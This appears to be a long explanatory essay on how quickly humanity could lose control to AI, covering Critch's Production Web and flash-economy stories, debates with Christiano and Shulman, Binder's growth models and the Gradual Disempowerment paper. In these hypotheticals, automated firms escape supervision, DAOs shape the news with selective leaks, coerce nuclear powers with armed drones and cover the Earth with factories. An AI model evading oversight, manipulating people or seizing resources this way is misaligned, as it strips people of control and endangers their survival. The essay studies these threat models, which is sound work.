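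In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch put the chance of AGI before the end of 2029 at 80%, and the chance that people would fatally lose control of one of the first such systems at about 35%. Critch gave a further 50% chance that humanity would survive that stage but gradually give up control of the Earth and die out as a result. Critch expected most of this risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. On this timeline, humanity would lose control over about ten years and die out over another ten.

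That forecast was much more pessimistic than Critch's earlier one. In the comments on the 2021 post, Critch had estimated at least a 10% chance, over the whole century, that competing cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out.

The 2024 post also explains why an economy could grow while its people die. Critch divided industries into a machine economy, which includes mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, and a human economy, which includes healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. The machine economy can maintain and expand itself without the human economy. If machines do all the work and own or control the proceeds, a steelworks can keep expanding even if the food industry fails.

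### Walking to a restaurant

Critch calls what the versions have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that keeps its direction whichever agents carry out its steps. An everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who leads, and the leader may change several times before the group arrives.

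Critch thinks it may be easier to steer a whole group of companies away from dangerous AI than to stop just one, as it may be easier to persuade a group of friends to skip a restaurant than to keep one of them from going along. Shutting down one company, or improving its software, leaves every other company under the same pressure, and a competitor can take over any business the first one gives up.

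Such a process usually has feedback that keeps it on course. In the restaurant example, the feedback is the straggler's wish to rejoin the group, and in the Production Web it is competition, which removes slow producers whoever they are. Critch therefore wants to give each AI system a strong preference against harming or sidelining people, and also to reduce the competitive pressure and make it easier for companies to cooperate. Some of these processes are useful, and Critch endorses a proposal for market-like competition between providers of AI regulation, which might help rules keep up with the technology.

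According to *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, processes like the Production Web can arise whatever the speed of the agents, because they depend on how the agents interact. This is hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible. If everything sped up equally, including human responses, the Production Web would form sooner, but people would have just as many chances to stop it.

The claim is weaker if only some of the agents speed up, because their relative speed is part of how they interact. If half of a group of walkers starts running, a walker who stops to tie a shoelace can no longer catch up, and soon the walkers have no say in where the group is going.

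The Production Web depends on machines being faster than people. Automated firms choose each other as partners because people are slow, and they escape supervision because banks and auditors cannot keep up. Critch wrote that how and when these institutions fall behind doesn't matter, as long as they eventually do. The process can therefore run at almost any absolute speed, provided that machines stay faster than people, and uneven compression widens that gap.

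The story also has an upper limit on speed, since a firm that advanced too fast for its rivals to copy would become a monopoly. Critch did think speed could affect the outcome, and noted in discussing automated warfare that a slow war gives people more opportunities to make peace.

### How many years competition needs

A simple model shows how long automated firms might take to displace the rest. Let *x* be their share of total output, and let *s* be the amount by which their yearly growth rate exceeds that of other firms. Then

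d*x*/d*t* = *s* · *x*(1 − *x*)

The change is slow at first because there are few automated firms to grow, and slow at the end because there are few other firms left to displace. In between, the ratio of automated to conventional output, *x*/(1 − *x*), is multiplied by e^*s* every year. When the share goes from 1% to 99%, this ratio rises from 1/99 to 99, or 9,801-fold. The time required is

*t* = ln(9,801)/*s* ≈ 9.2/*s* years

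This comes to 92 years at *s* = 0.1, 18 years at *s* = 0.5 and about 3 years at *s* = 3. If conventional firms stay the same size, automated firms must grow by about 11% a year in the first case and 65% in the second, and become about twenty times as large every year in the third.

At *s* = 0.5, automated firms take nearly five years to go from 1% to 10% of output, and about nine more to reach 90%. A government that waits until they reach 10% has already used about a quarter of the time they take to go from 1% to 99%.

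Real firms rarely gain on their rivals at close to these higher rates. Amazon's sales grew about 34% a year between 1998 and 2020, from about $0.6 billion to $386 billion. If other retailers grew by 4% a year, *s* is about 0.25. A class of firms that outgrew the others at this rate would need about 37 years to go from a 1% share to a 99% share.

New firms replace old ones even more slowly. In the United States, roughly one business in ten closes in a typical year, and about as many open. Even if every new business were fully automated, conventional businesses closing at that rate would take about 44 years to fall to 1% of the total. Reaching 1% in five years would require 60% of the remaining conventional businesses to close each year.

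If the Production Web had to grow entirely out of new companies, then, "a few years" would be far too short by any historical standard. But existing firms can also convert. Critch and Russell have almost every company either close or become fully automated, and a company that buys management software keeps its buildings, licences and customers. If a fraction *c* of the remaining conventional firms converts each year, the equation becomes

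d*x*/d*t* = *s* · *x*(1 − *x*) + *c*(1 − *x*)

With *s* = 0.5 and no conversion, the change takes 18 years. If conventional firms convert at a rate of 10% a year, it takes between ten and eleven years, and at 30% a year it takes seven. Conversion speeds the change most at the start, when there are hardly any automated firms to compete with conventional ones. Surveys of business adoption mostly measure this conversion, and only its early stages.

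Contracts, regulation and customer caution also slow the process down. A supplier with a three-year contract keeps its customer for three years even if an automated rival is much cheaper, though the supplier's own managers can still automate the work and keep the contract. Regulation can delay both displacement and conversion, for instance by requiring a person to approve each loan. Customers may want to see several years of good results before they trust an automated firm with their savings or their health.

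One reviewer of Critch's post thought it paid too little attention to such obstacles. The post assumes that a large part of the economy will always make the most efficient change, but big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. This objection is a good reason to doubt an *s* of 3, which would require automated firms to win nearly all the business in a market almost as soon as they entered it. It is a weaker reason to doubt quick conversion, which needs only the consent of a firm's managers or owners.

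The timeline therefore probably depends most on how quickly the large existing firms that supply food, power, transport and credit automate. People could reach the point of no return once they depend on these firms and can no longer direct them, even if the firms still employ some human workers. A web that needs no people at all takes longer, because someone must also build robots for its mines and factories.

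### Would an aligned firm behave any differently?

Christiano objected in the comments on Critch's post that automated firms could win quickly without harming anyone. Competition explains why a firm would automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it can, but not why it would stop serving its owners. A firm whose AI was aligned with its shareholders could do the same things and give them the proceeds. It would spend some of those proceeds on keeping the air breathable, since its shareholders need to breathe. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the story must be badly misaligned.

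Another reader answered that companies do not serve their shareholders so completely even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live. But such a company still pays its shareholders, who can use the money and their votes to get the pollution stopped, while the shareholders in Critch's story eventually get nothing.

Competition might force aligned firms to neglect people if looking after people were expensive. Christiano thought the cost was far too small. Suppose that the average investor saves 99% of income and one investor saves only 95%, spending the rest on a good life. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is actually closer to a third:

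10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The investor would still be thousands of times richer than before. The loss depends on how much the economy grows, and is the same whether that growth takes ten years or a thousand.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A system that is right 99.99% of the time has almost no chance of making a million decisions in a row without an error. Companies would also choose less alignment than they could have. At first the board meets regularly with the automated chief executive and corrects its course. Then the board notices that these meetings slow the company down, and tells the system to carry on without them. The system warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board answers that done is better than perfect. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, partly because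 competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

Christiano did not accept that such a system was aligned. In his view, a system that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants has the fault that alignment research is meant to remove. A well-aligned chief executive would know that the owners wanted to stay alive and would act on that without waiting for a board meeting.

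Critch's reply depends on speed in a way that Christiano's objection does not. To take an invented example, suppose a company works for 28 days and then stops for two while the board reviews its decisions. It loses about 7% of its time, which may well be tolerable. If its software becomes ten times as fast, it makes the same number of decisions in 2.8 days. The board still needs two days to review them, so the company is idle 42% of the time. At a hundred times the original speed, it is idle 88% of the time, and an equally fast rival that skips the reviews produces about eight times as much.

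If people have to check the systems to keep them aligned, faster AI makes checking more expensive and gives boards a stronger reason to stop. Otherwise, greater speed only makes the owners rich sooner. Companies could reduce the cost by reviewing a sample of decisions or by letting the software keep running during the review, but in the second case the board would learn about mistakes only after the company had acted on them.

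Which of these applies is a question about alignment that the Production Web story doesn't settle. Christiano seems to be right on the narrower point that a company that lets its own shareholders suffocate is not aligned with them in any useful sense. But Critch's mechanism explains why companies might put misaligned systems in charge even if better ones were available, and it does so better when time is short.

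Carl Shulman added that governments would have to be fooled as well. If AI advisers were honest enough not to lie about a coming extinction, they would warn the leaders of the United States and China that they too were going to die. Shulman thought that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, because they were few enough to reach a deal and could make considerable sacrifices for it while staying ahead of smaller rivals. He conceded that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

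Another commenter thought instead that slow progress makes this kind of failure less dangerous, though it helps less here than it does against a single rebellious machine. In the slow story, people have to keep failing to cooperate for years, despite having opportunities and reasons to stop, while a fast story requires a much shorter lapse.

By 2024 Critch had another answer to Christiano, which applies even if AI obeys its owners perfectly. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the owners themselves cause the problem. Critch expected that 1% to 10% of people would knowingly tolerate an economy replacing humanity. Some would care only about their own goals, and others would dislike humanity or regard AI as its rightful successor. Critch based this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, and thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and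 perhaps as many as 10%, already felt that way.

This removes the need for misaligned machines, but the small minority would still have to gain control of the economy. Suppose its members begin with 1% of output in 2030 and need half of it by 2040. Their firms would need an *s* of about 0.46 by the formula above, almost twice Amazon's. If they begin with 10%, an *s* of 0.22 is enough, slightly less than Amazon's. But Christiano's savings example suggests that indifference to other people does not by itself bring much faster growth, so the minority would need another advantage over owners who want humanity to survive.

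## Critch's fast version: the same economy in under two years

Critch calls the fourth version of the Production Web story, 1d, a flash economy. Automated organisations again compete, trade with each other and destroy what people need to live, but people lose control of them in under two years. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* includes fast stories partly because very sudden change could take humanity by surprise. They are also easier to describe in technical terms because they leave more decisions to machines. Critch suggested that some AI researchers might start with a fast story and then work out what changes when slower humans carry out some steps.

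### From a new currency to self-copying factories

On day 1, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency, GasCoin. To get people to use it, CoinMart releases free software that can bargain in ordinary language. Programmers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are programs that hold money and do business without a human manager. A DAO searches the web for deals that companies might profit from, arranges them by email and takes a cut in GasCoin. Five DAOs are running by day 30, and dozens by day 60.

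Most of the DAOs soon work out that they would earn more if they bargained better, so they rent computers from human companies and start doing research. By day 90, many can predict how companies and the stock market will behave. One DAO sets up anonymous news sites and leaks true information about companies, choosing leaks that will make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. Others copy the idea. By day 150, DAOs have deals with almost every major company.

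Construction begins within six months. DAOs pay mining, building and robotics companies to build large, well-defended facilities and fill them with DAO-designed machines. In the second half of the year, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys control of many large property companies and hires about 100,000 carpenters, almost a tenth of the world's total. With help from robots, they build 10,000 free houses a day. Robots then replace the carpenters, who get generous severance pay, and by the end of month 12 the robots are building 100,000 houses a day. Automated farms are on course to feed a large part of humanity for free.

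Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear power to give up its weapons, in some cases by sending armed drones to its leaders. Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Over the following months people realise what is happening, but too late to stop it. Farmland, water and oxygen are lost "eventually", as in the slow versions, so the two years cover only the loss of control.

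### What Critch added to make it fast

The slow story begins with management software that gradually takes over office work. The flash economy requires AI to improve much more suddenly, because the DAOs go from sending business emails to outguessing investors in about three months.

The fast version also depends on the starting software being freely available. If CoinMart had kept its program secret, it might have ended up owning everything. Open code lets dozens of DAOs start almost level, but it doesn't keep them level, since each does its own research and has little reason to publish the results. Suppose the leading DAO doubles its abilities every two weeks and its rivals need eight weeks to copy an improvement. The leader is then always 16 times ahead. Several DAOs can stay in the race only if they copy each other very quickly or make the same discoveries at about the same time.

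In the slow versions, cheap goods are enough to keep most people content. In the fast version, the DAOs also choose what people read, and people generally feel that humanity has won the lottery. Some religious leaders call the DAOs a miracle. The DAOs give homeowners cars, yachts and sometimes new houses, because falling house prices might otherwise lead them to demand regulation. Some officials worry, but because the DAOs seem to be doing good, governments act more slowly than they would in a pandemic.

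Finally, Critch made construction extremely fast. The first houses take a team of ten carpenters six hours each, not far from the record of three and a half hours for a team without robots. The self-copying factories also take about six hours to assemble.

### Competition or superhuman skill?

Competition still matters in the flash economy. DAOs improve their bargaining to earn more, copy the news sites that worked and fortify their territory in case of war with each other. Critch thought self-copying factories were more likely to appear with several owners than with one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), the researcher Damon Binder gives an example of how strong this pressure could be. Two countries start with automated economies of equal size that could each more than double in a year. If one reinvests everything and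 the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years.

A single organisation with the DAOs' abilities could have done nearly everything in the story without any rivals. It could have predicted the stock market, shaped the news and disarmed the nuclear powers, and Critch was sure that a single system could also cover the Earth with factories. DAOs with ordinary abilities would compete just as hard but achieve much less. Superhuman skill therefore seems to matter more than competition between day 60 and the second year. The three largest DAOs even agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors, the kind of bargain that boards and governments fail to reach in the slow versions.

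The deals with companies are easier to explain. If the share of major companies that work with DAOs rises from 1% on day 60 to 90% on day 150, about 2.5% of the remaining companies must sign up every day. That is implausibly fast for replacing management, but a company can accept a profitable introduction by email in an afternoon. Almost every company could have such a deal and still be run by its own managers.

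Critch's post also contains a "flash war", which depends more on competition between countries. Two countries each have a system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with everything it has. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In another version, people make the final decision, but they have public orders to retaliate and the system misinforms them, so the result is the same. None of these machines has to be unusually capable. The weapons also exist before the story begins, whereas the flash economy has to build most of its machinery.

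### Factories that multiply sixfold in a day

Each of Critch's factories produces five more every day until it runs out of resources and shuts down. If nothing ran out, the number of factories would be six times larger each day. One factory would become more than a billion in twelve days:

6^12 ≈ 2.2 billion

If each factory took up one hectare, they would cover the whole planet, oceans included, two days later. Critch has the expansion take months, so something must slow the factories down long before that.

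Energy is one likely limit. A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. An economy that runs on such systems cannot sustain a growth rate above one divided by this time. Sixfold growth in a day is a continuous rate of ln 6, or about 1.8 per day, which requires a payback time of less than about 13 hours.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system to copy itself as fast as possible. It uses very thin panels that last one year instead of twenty-five. Without storage or long power lines, it generates the energy needed to build it in 1.7 days, assuming that making the materials takes as much energy as it does now. If industry could make them with the least energy that thermodynamics allows, this would take about ten hours. But processing the materials also takes time, which limits the system to doubling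 about every 22 hours at best, while Critch's factories double every nine hours. A solar field completed at sunset also produces nothing until morning, by which time a factory with a six-hour assembly time should already have a copy.

The factories could grow faster for a few days on fuel or electricity from elsewhere, but they couldn't keep that up while covering a planet. Critch took no position on how fast the story could really happen, so this limit is mainly a reason to replace the six hours with a better estimate.

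### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Suppose the automated economy begins with 0.1% of today's industrial capital. It needs about ten doublings to match today's total, since 2^10 is 1,024. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month.

A robot can pay for itself much faster than that. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. It does about $260,000 worth of work a year and earns back its price in six weeks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a price of $100,000 and a lower return, and still get less than six months. Outside investment could make the number of robots grow even faster. But a robot's earnings depend on human wages, and building more robots requires first mining the metal, making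 the motors and generating the power.

Binder, who works at Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated how fast the whole supply chain could reproduce. The US government publishes tables that show what about 400 industries buy from each other. If robots and computers do all the work, nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

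Here *x* is the yearly output of each industry. *A* is the materials industries use up per dollar of output, *D* is the equipment that wears out, and *B* is the stock of equipment they need. The equation gives the highest rate at which the economy can grow without running short of anything it makes.

Binder found that output could double every nine months to 1.2 years with present-day methods, after allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining and energy. If people consume part of the output, the range is 1.2 to 2.2 years. Tom Davidson, who built the compute-based takeoff model, and Rose Hadshar had reached a similar figure, about one year, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) by asking how long a dollar's worth of physical capital takes to produce another dollar's worth.

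Both estimates assume that AI can already do all the work, but not that it invents anything. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder keeps to existing and historical technology but lets factories change their methods. They no longer need offices or driver's cabs, and they can use cheap machines that wear out sooner. Some could return to the methods of 1947, when a steel mill needed many more workers but less machinery for each ton of steel. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

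| What is growing | One doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Automated economy with today's methods, all output reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years | 7.5 to 12 years |
| The same economy, with people consuming part of the output | 1.2 to 2.2 years | 12 to 22 years |
| Automated economy with methods suited to cheap robot labour, all output reinvested | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 7 years |
| Short-lived solar power system, including the factories that make it | 10 days to 1 month | 3 to 10 months |
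| Critch's self-copying factories | 9 hours | 4 days |

Only the solar power system comes close to fitting into Critch's second year, and it doesn't include robots, vehicles or chips. Binder thinks those could be harder to speed up because their supply chains are longer.

Some readers thought far faster growth was possible. An engineer who commented on Part 3 proposed making most of the machinery five times smaller, because many industrial processes would then run five times as fast, and estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* suggested breeding creatures that multiply like fruit flies, which can double their total mass in one to three days, and merging them into larger biological robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in less than two days, and a bacterium that doubles in under ten minutes. So matter can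 copy itself as fast as Critch describes. But the bacterium doesn't have to mine ore, and Binder points out that fast-growing algae can't generate electricity or hold up a large structure.

Construction time becomes a more serious limit as growth speeds up. Let *a* be the new capital that each dollar of existing capital produces in a year, and let *τ* be the delay before the new capital can be used. Then

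*g* = *a* · e^(−*gτ*)

A factory that takes six months to build has an average delay of about three months, because some of its materials arrive near the end. For the economy to double every month, *g* must be 8.3 a year. Without a delay, each dollar of capital would have to produce about $8.30 of new capital a year. With a three-month delay, it would have to produce eight times as much, or about $67, because the economy must double three times during the delay. In Binder's automated version of the US economy, each dollar of capital produces about 60 cents a year at today's operating hours. Monthly doubling would require building factories in weeks, as well as better machines.

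### Starting with the factories that exist

The table assumes that the economy already produces the right mix of goods. At present it makes many consumer goods but few of the machines that make machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder models the shift to that mix, with consumption held at today's level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Electricity takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. Running every plant around the clock would shorten the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four.

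Oil would run short early. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power, at the costs expected for 2030, would lengthen the doubling time to around a year and a half. Metals are less of a problem. Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two or three times as much equipment per ton, but this would barely slow the economy because mining is a small part of it. The economy could also still double every year if mines take three years to open, as long as miners open enough of them at once. But they would have to start three years before anyone needs the ore, when Critch's DAOs don't yet exist.

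Humanoid robot production is growing quickly, but from a very low level. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling output every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, since the robots could do little useful work. Manufacturers sold about 570,000 robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, but at recent growth rates, production of these arms takes eight years to double.

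Critch's housing project would need about 250,000 robots to build 100,000 houses a day. If 100,000 carpenters build 10,000 houses a day in six-hour shifts, that output requires a million carpenters, or a quarter as many robots working at the same speed around the clock. This is about 15 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. The world makes enough precision gears, which each robot needs in its joints, for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else used the gears. The number of robots is therefore plausible, but new factories couldn't build them in time. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, where converting a car plant takes six to ten months. A factory begun in month six would open around month 12, when the robots in the story have already replaced the carpenters.

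Denain and Rivière also looked at past surges in demand for complicated goods. In the Second World War, yearly growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, even with government funding. If robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, they thought manufacturers clearly could reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and might reach 5 to 10 million. They assumed ordinary people would run the factories and left out robots that help build robots, so superhuman managers might do better, though they would still have to wait for the first new factories.

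These estimates also leave out most political and administrative delays. For Part 3, Binder excluded all regulatory delays and ignored the existing waits, sometimes years long, for equipment such as turbines and transformers. He argues that regulation would slow an automated economy without stopping it, because the profits would go to whichever state or country allowed the robots. That resembles version 1c, in which strict countries have to relax their rules. He also calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of the century, but a few years is longer than Critch's whole story.

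Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* describes Binder's work on energy as the only known public example of this kind of engineering study with explicit assumptions about AI. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought the series showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. Evidence about what is possible is enough to test a story like Critch's. If the fastest economy that Binder can justify with known methods needs several years to replace today's, replacing it in the second year requires technology that nobody has yet designed.

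### Losing control before the factories are ready

Like the slower web, the flash economy could escape human control while people still did its physical work. In the Asterisk conversation, Cotra said AI would probably have to be self-sufficient before it could kill everyone, since it would otherwise lose the workers who kept it running. She thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years and gave a median estimate of 50 years. Lee argued that a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is too expensive to use, and that much of what chip workers know is not in any textbook.

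But Lee accepted that AI might be able to run a whole society a decade or more before then, by giving orders to people who wore cameras and earpieces. It would need tens of millions of them, because someone has to be on site when, for example, a machine at a mine in Chile gets stuck. Lee hoped that people would refuse to live like that. In the flash economy, nobody has to ask people to accept such a life, because DAOs hire them through ordinary companies and pay them well.

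Stretching the physical steps to realistic lengths therefore leaves the first 150 days of Critch's calendar almost unchanged, because research, trading, email and news sites need computers and electricity but no new mines. On day 150, people still own and operate the power stations, and a government could cut off the DAOs without anyone going hungry. But it may lack a reason to do so, or officials who understand what the DAOs are doing. If it waits until the DAOs supply much of the world's food, a shutdown would do far more harm. The DAOs could take over that supply by buying existing farms and food companies, which requires money and lawyers but little construction.

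The free houses are harder to fit into the story. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. A DAO that builds 100,000 houses a day would compete for cement and carpenters with DAOs that want factories. It could still give away existing yachts, but most people would notice that building materials and cars cost more. They might object much sooner than Critch's grateful public does. But Binder also thinks more people might work in factories during the boom, and those workers would have a reason to want it to continue.

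## Gradual disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state

In Critch's stories, automated firms escape control because they work faster than their human supervisors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead examines why firms and governments serve people at all. It argues that they do so largely because they need people, and that AI could remove that need. People could then lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Solving the alignment problem would therefore not be enough to prevent this, though it would prevent most of what goes wrong in Christiano's stories.

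### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that large social systems mostly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn their living by supplying it. The customer can pay because someone pays for the customer's work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

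People keep these systems useful to them in two ways. They vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because a factory needs workers and an army needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

The third step is that AI weakens both kinds. A union can't threaten a company that has no employees, and people without wages have little money to withhold. The fourth step is that AI will be better at earning whatever rewards a system offers, including rewards for doing harm. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, gave the example of clickbait videos in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. People who make them know they waste viewers' time, but those who make something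 better get fewer views. Giving every video maker an obedient AI would not change what the market rewards.

Losses in one system then spread to the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which brings looser rules and more profit. Attempts to fix the problem can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. In the last step, so many systems no longer follow human wishes that people cannot control resources or change what happens, and they may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

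The economist Tyler Cowen replied that humans were never in control, and that AI systems in China and America were unlikely to collude against them. Mowshowitz answered in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the argument doesn't need collusion. People never had a common plan, but they shaped events because almost everything depended on their cooperation. Mowshowitz did think the argument also needed the premise that owners will increasingly let AI systems act without supervision, as the company boards do in Critch's example.

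### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. GDP grows quickly, while a growing share of economic activity goes to building computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but little say in the states where they live.

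In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. Machines might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making the things people need because other customers pay more. Entertainment could still be cheap, since it needs little besides computing power.

For timing, the distinction resembles the one between the point of no return and the final harm. Duvenaud described a possibly long period in which people live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The frightening part begins when that economy has doubled so many times that something basic runs short. By then, an acre that supports a few dozen people might be able to run millions of digital minds, and keeping it for people could come to seem selfish.

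How long this takes depends almost entirely on how fast the economy grows. Ten doublings of the economy take about 230 years at 3% annual growth, but only three to seven years at Binder's faster rates for an automated economy. Relative disempowerment doesn't require any of those doublings, because people could lose their say in an economy no larger than today's if machines did the work and made the decisions.

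### What "gradual" means in years

The paper gives no timetable of its own. It calls the process gradual because the process needs no sudden jump in what AI can do. It quotes Critch's forecast that people will lose control mostly in the 2030s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 remark that a decline of this kind might take relatively long to play out. It also notes that economies, cultures and states have changed radically "in a matter of years", as when governments seized property or revoked rights.

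Duvenaud was only slightly more specific in the interview. He put the chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%, but didn't divide this between sudden and gradual causes. He called the later stages fuzzy and far in the future. He thought the most likely path was a mixture, in which people gradually lose touch with the state and much of the army becomes automated, and then a coup or some other quick takeover finishes the process.

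Mowshowitz, writing in early 2025, expected far less time. He thought "gradual" could mean only a handful of years, like the "slow" in slow takeoff. The researcher known as Davidad expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years, through economic competition or psychological dependence on AI, and Mowshowitz found this forecast plausible. Davidad put human extinction 10 to 20 years away, because robotics is difficult. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, suggested the whole process could take five to ten years. Mowshowitz thought the point of no return could easily come sooner.

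At the other extreme, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), set around 2049, describes democracies that keep their elections over thirty years while real decisions move to AI systems. This happens because governments prioritize visible crises over slow problems. Each crisis takes money and analysts away from long-range work, and experts leave because they can never finish anything. Eventually too few people remain who could challenge the AI systems' recommendations, and rebuilding their institutions costs more than anyone will pay. In Sahoo's simulation, the shift becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if governments adopt safeguards such as formal procedures for contesting decisions.

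The forecasts differ by even more than their numbers do, because Davidad's includes the time needed to develop the AI, while Sahoo's starts once advanced AI already helps to govern. But a simulation's dates depend on the rates that go into it, and Sahoo's mechanism depends more on the number of crises than on the number of years. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an institution loses 10% of its remaining expertise in each crisis. After seven crises it has lost just over half, since 0.9^7 ≈ 0.48. This takes about two decades with one crisis every three years, and three and a half years with two crises a year. Faster AI progress could well make crises more frequent, but it would not speed up the training of new experts unless people also learned faster.

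### Wages that rise before they collapse

The paper includes a graph of how automation might affect wages, inspired by simulations that the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024. The share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero in a fixed time. Wages rise, then collapse before the last task is automated. The model assumes the fixed time, so the graph shows the order of events but not how long automation will take.

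A small model makes the reason clearer. Suppose that producing anything requires every kind of task, that machines can do a share *a* of the tasks, and that there are enough machines to do ten times as much work as all the people. With the kind of production function that Davidson used, but with ρ = −1, output and the wage are

*Y* = 1 / (*a*²/10 + (1 − *a*)²)

*w* = ((1 − *a*) · *Y*)²

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
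|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 99% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 9% |

At first, machines produce plenty of everything they can make, so the tasks that still need people limit output and become very valuable. Later, too many people compete for the few tasks left, which pushes the wage down. Once machines can do about 91% of the tasks, people earn more by doing the same work as machines for the same pay, which stops the wage from falling below 1.

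Economists often argue that people will always find work at some wage. Duvenaud accepts the principle but doubts that anyone would bother to hire people at that wage. Companies would not want twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, because children are unreliable and need supervision. Patients might one day feel the same about human surgeons. If dealing with a human worker costs more than the work is worth, no one will pay for it at any wage.

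Rising wages hide the danger for most of the transition. If automation proceeds steadily over twenty years, wages peak in year 14 and return to their starting level in year 18. If it takes five years, they peak after three and a half years and lose the whole gain in the next twelve or thirteen months. Workers whose pay has more than quadrupled have little reason to demand protection from automation, and in the five-year case they would have about a year to start demanding it before the gain was gone.

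The fall could also begin sooner than the model implies. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop training people, and people to stop training themselves, for jobs they think AI will soon do. Human skills would then decline before AI took over those jobs.

### Five elections or one

Suppose that labour's share of income falls evenly from 60% to 10% over twenty years. It loses 2.5 percentage points a year, and a country that votes every four years holds five elections, with the share at 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and then 10%. Voters can elect a government that promises to act, see it fail, and try another.

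Over five years, labour's share falls by ten points a year, and there is time for only one four-year election cycle. If the vote comes at the end of year four, the share is already down to 20%. If it comes after six months, the share is still 55% and few people have noticed anything. The next election comes four years later, when the share is 15%.

Assuming that labour's share of income falls evenly overstates how much time voters would have to respond. In the wage model, the share drops from 65% to 11% as machines go from doing 70% of tasks to 90%. In a twenty-year transition, that drop takes four years, so even the slow version includes only about one election during the steepest part. Twenty years would help mainly if people acted on forecasts while their wages were still rising.

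Governments can also act between elections. In 2020 the United States began sending payments to most households within weeks of passing a law. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that cash payments will make people dependent on the state. A protected share of ownership or a constitutional right to an income would leave people in a stronger position, but both take longer to arrange, so a government in a hurry will probably choose the payments.

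### Living on property

People who lose their wages may still own the companies that replaced them. If humans own all the AI, they also own its profits and could be richer than any previous generation.

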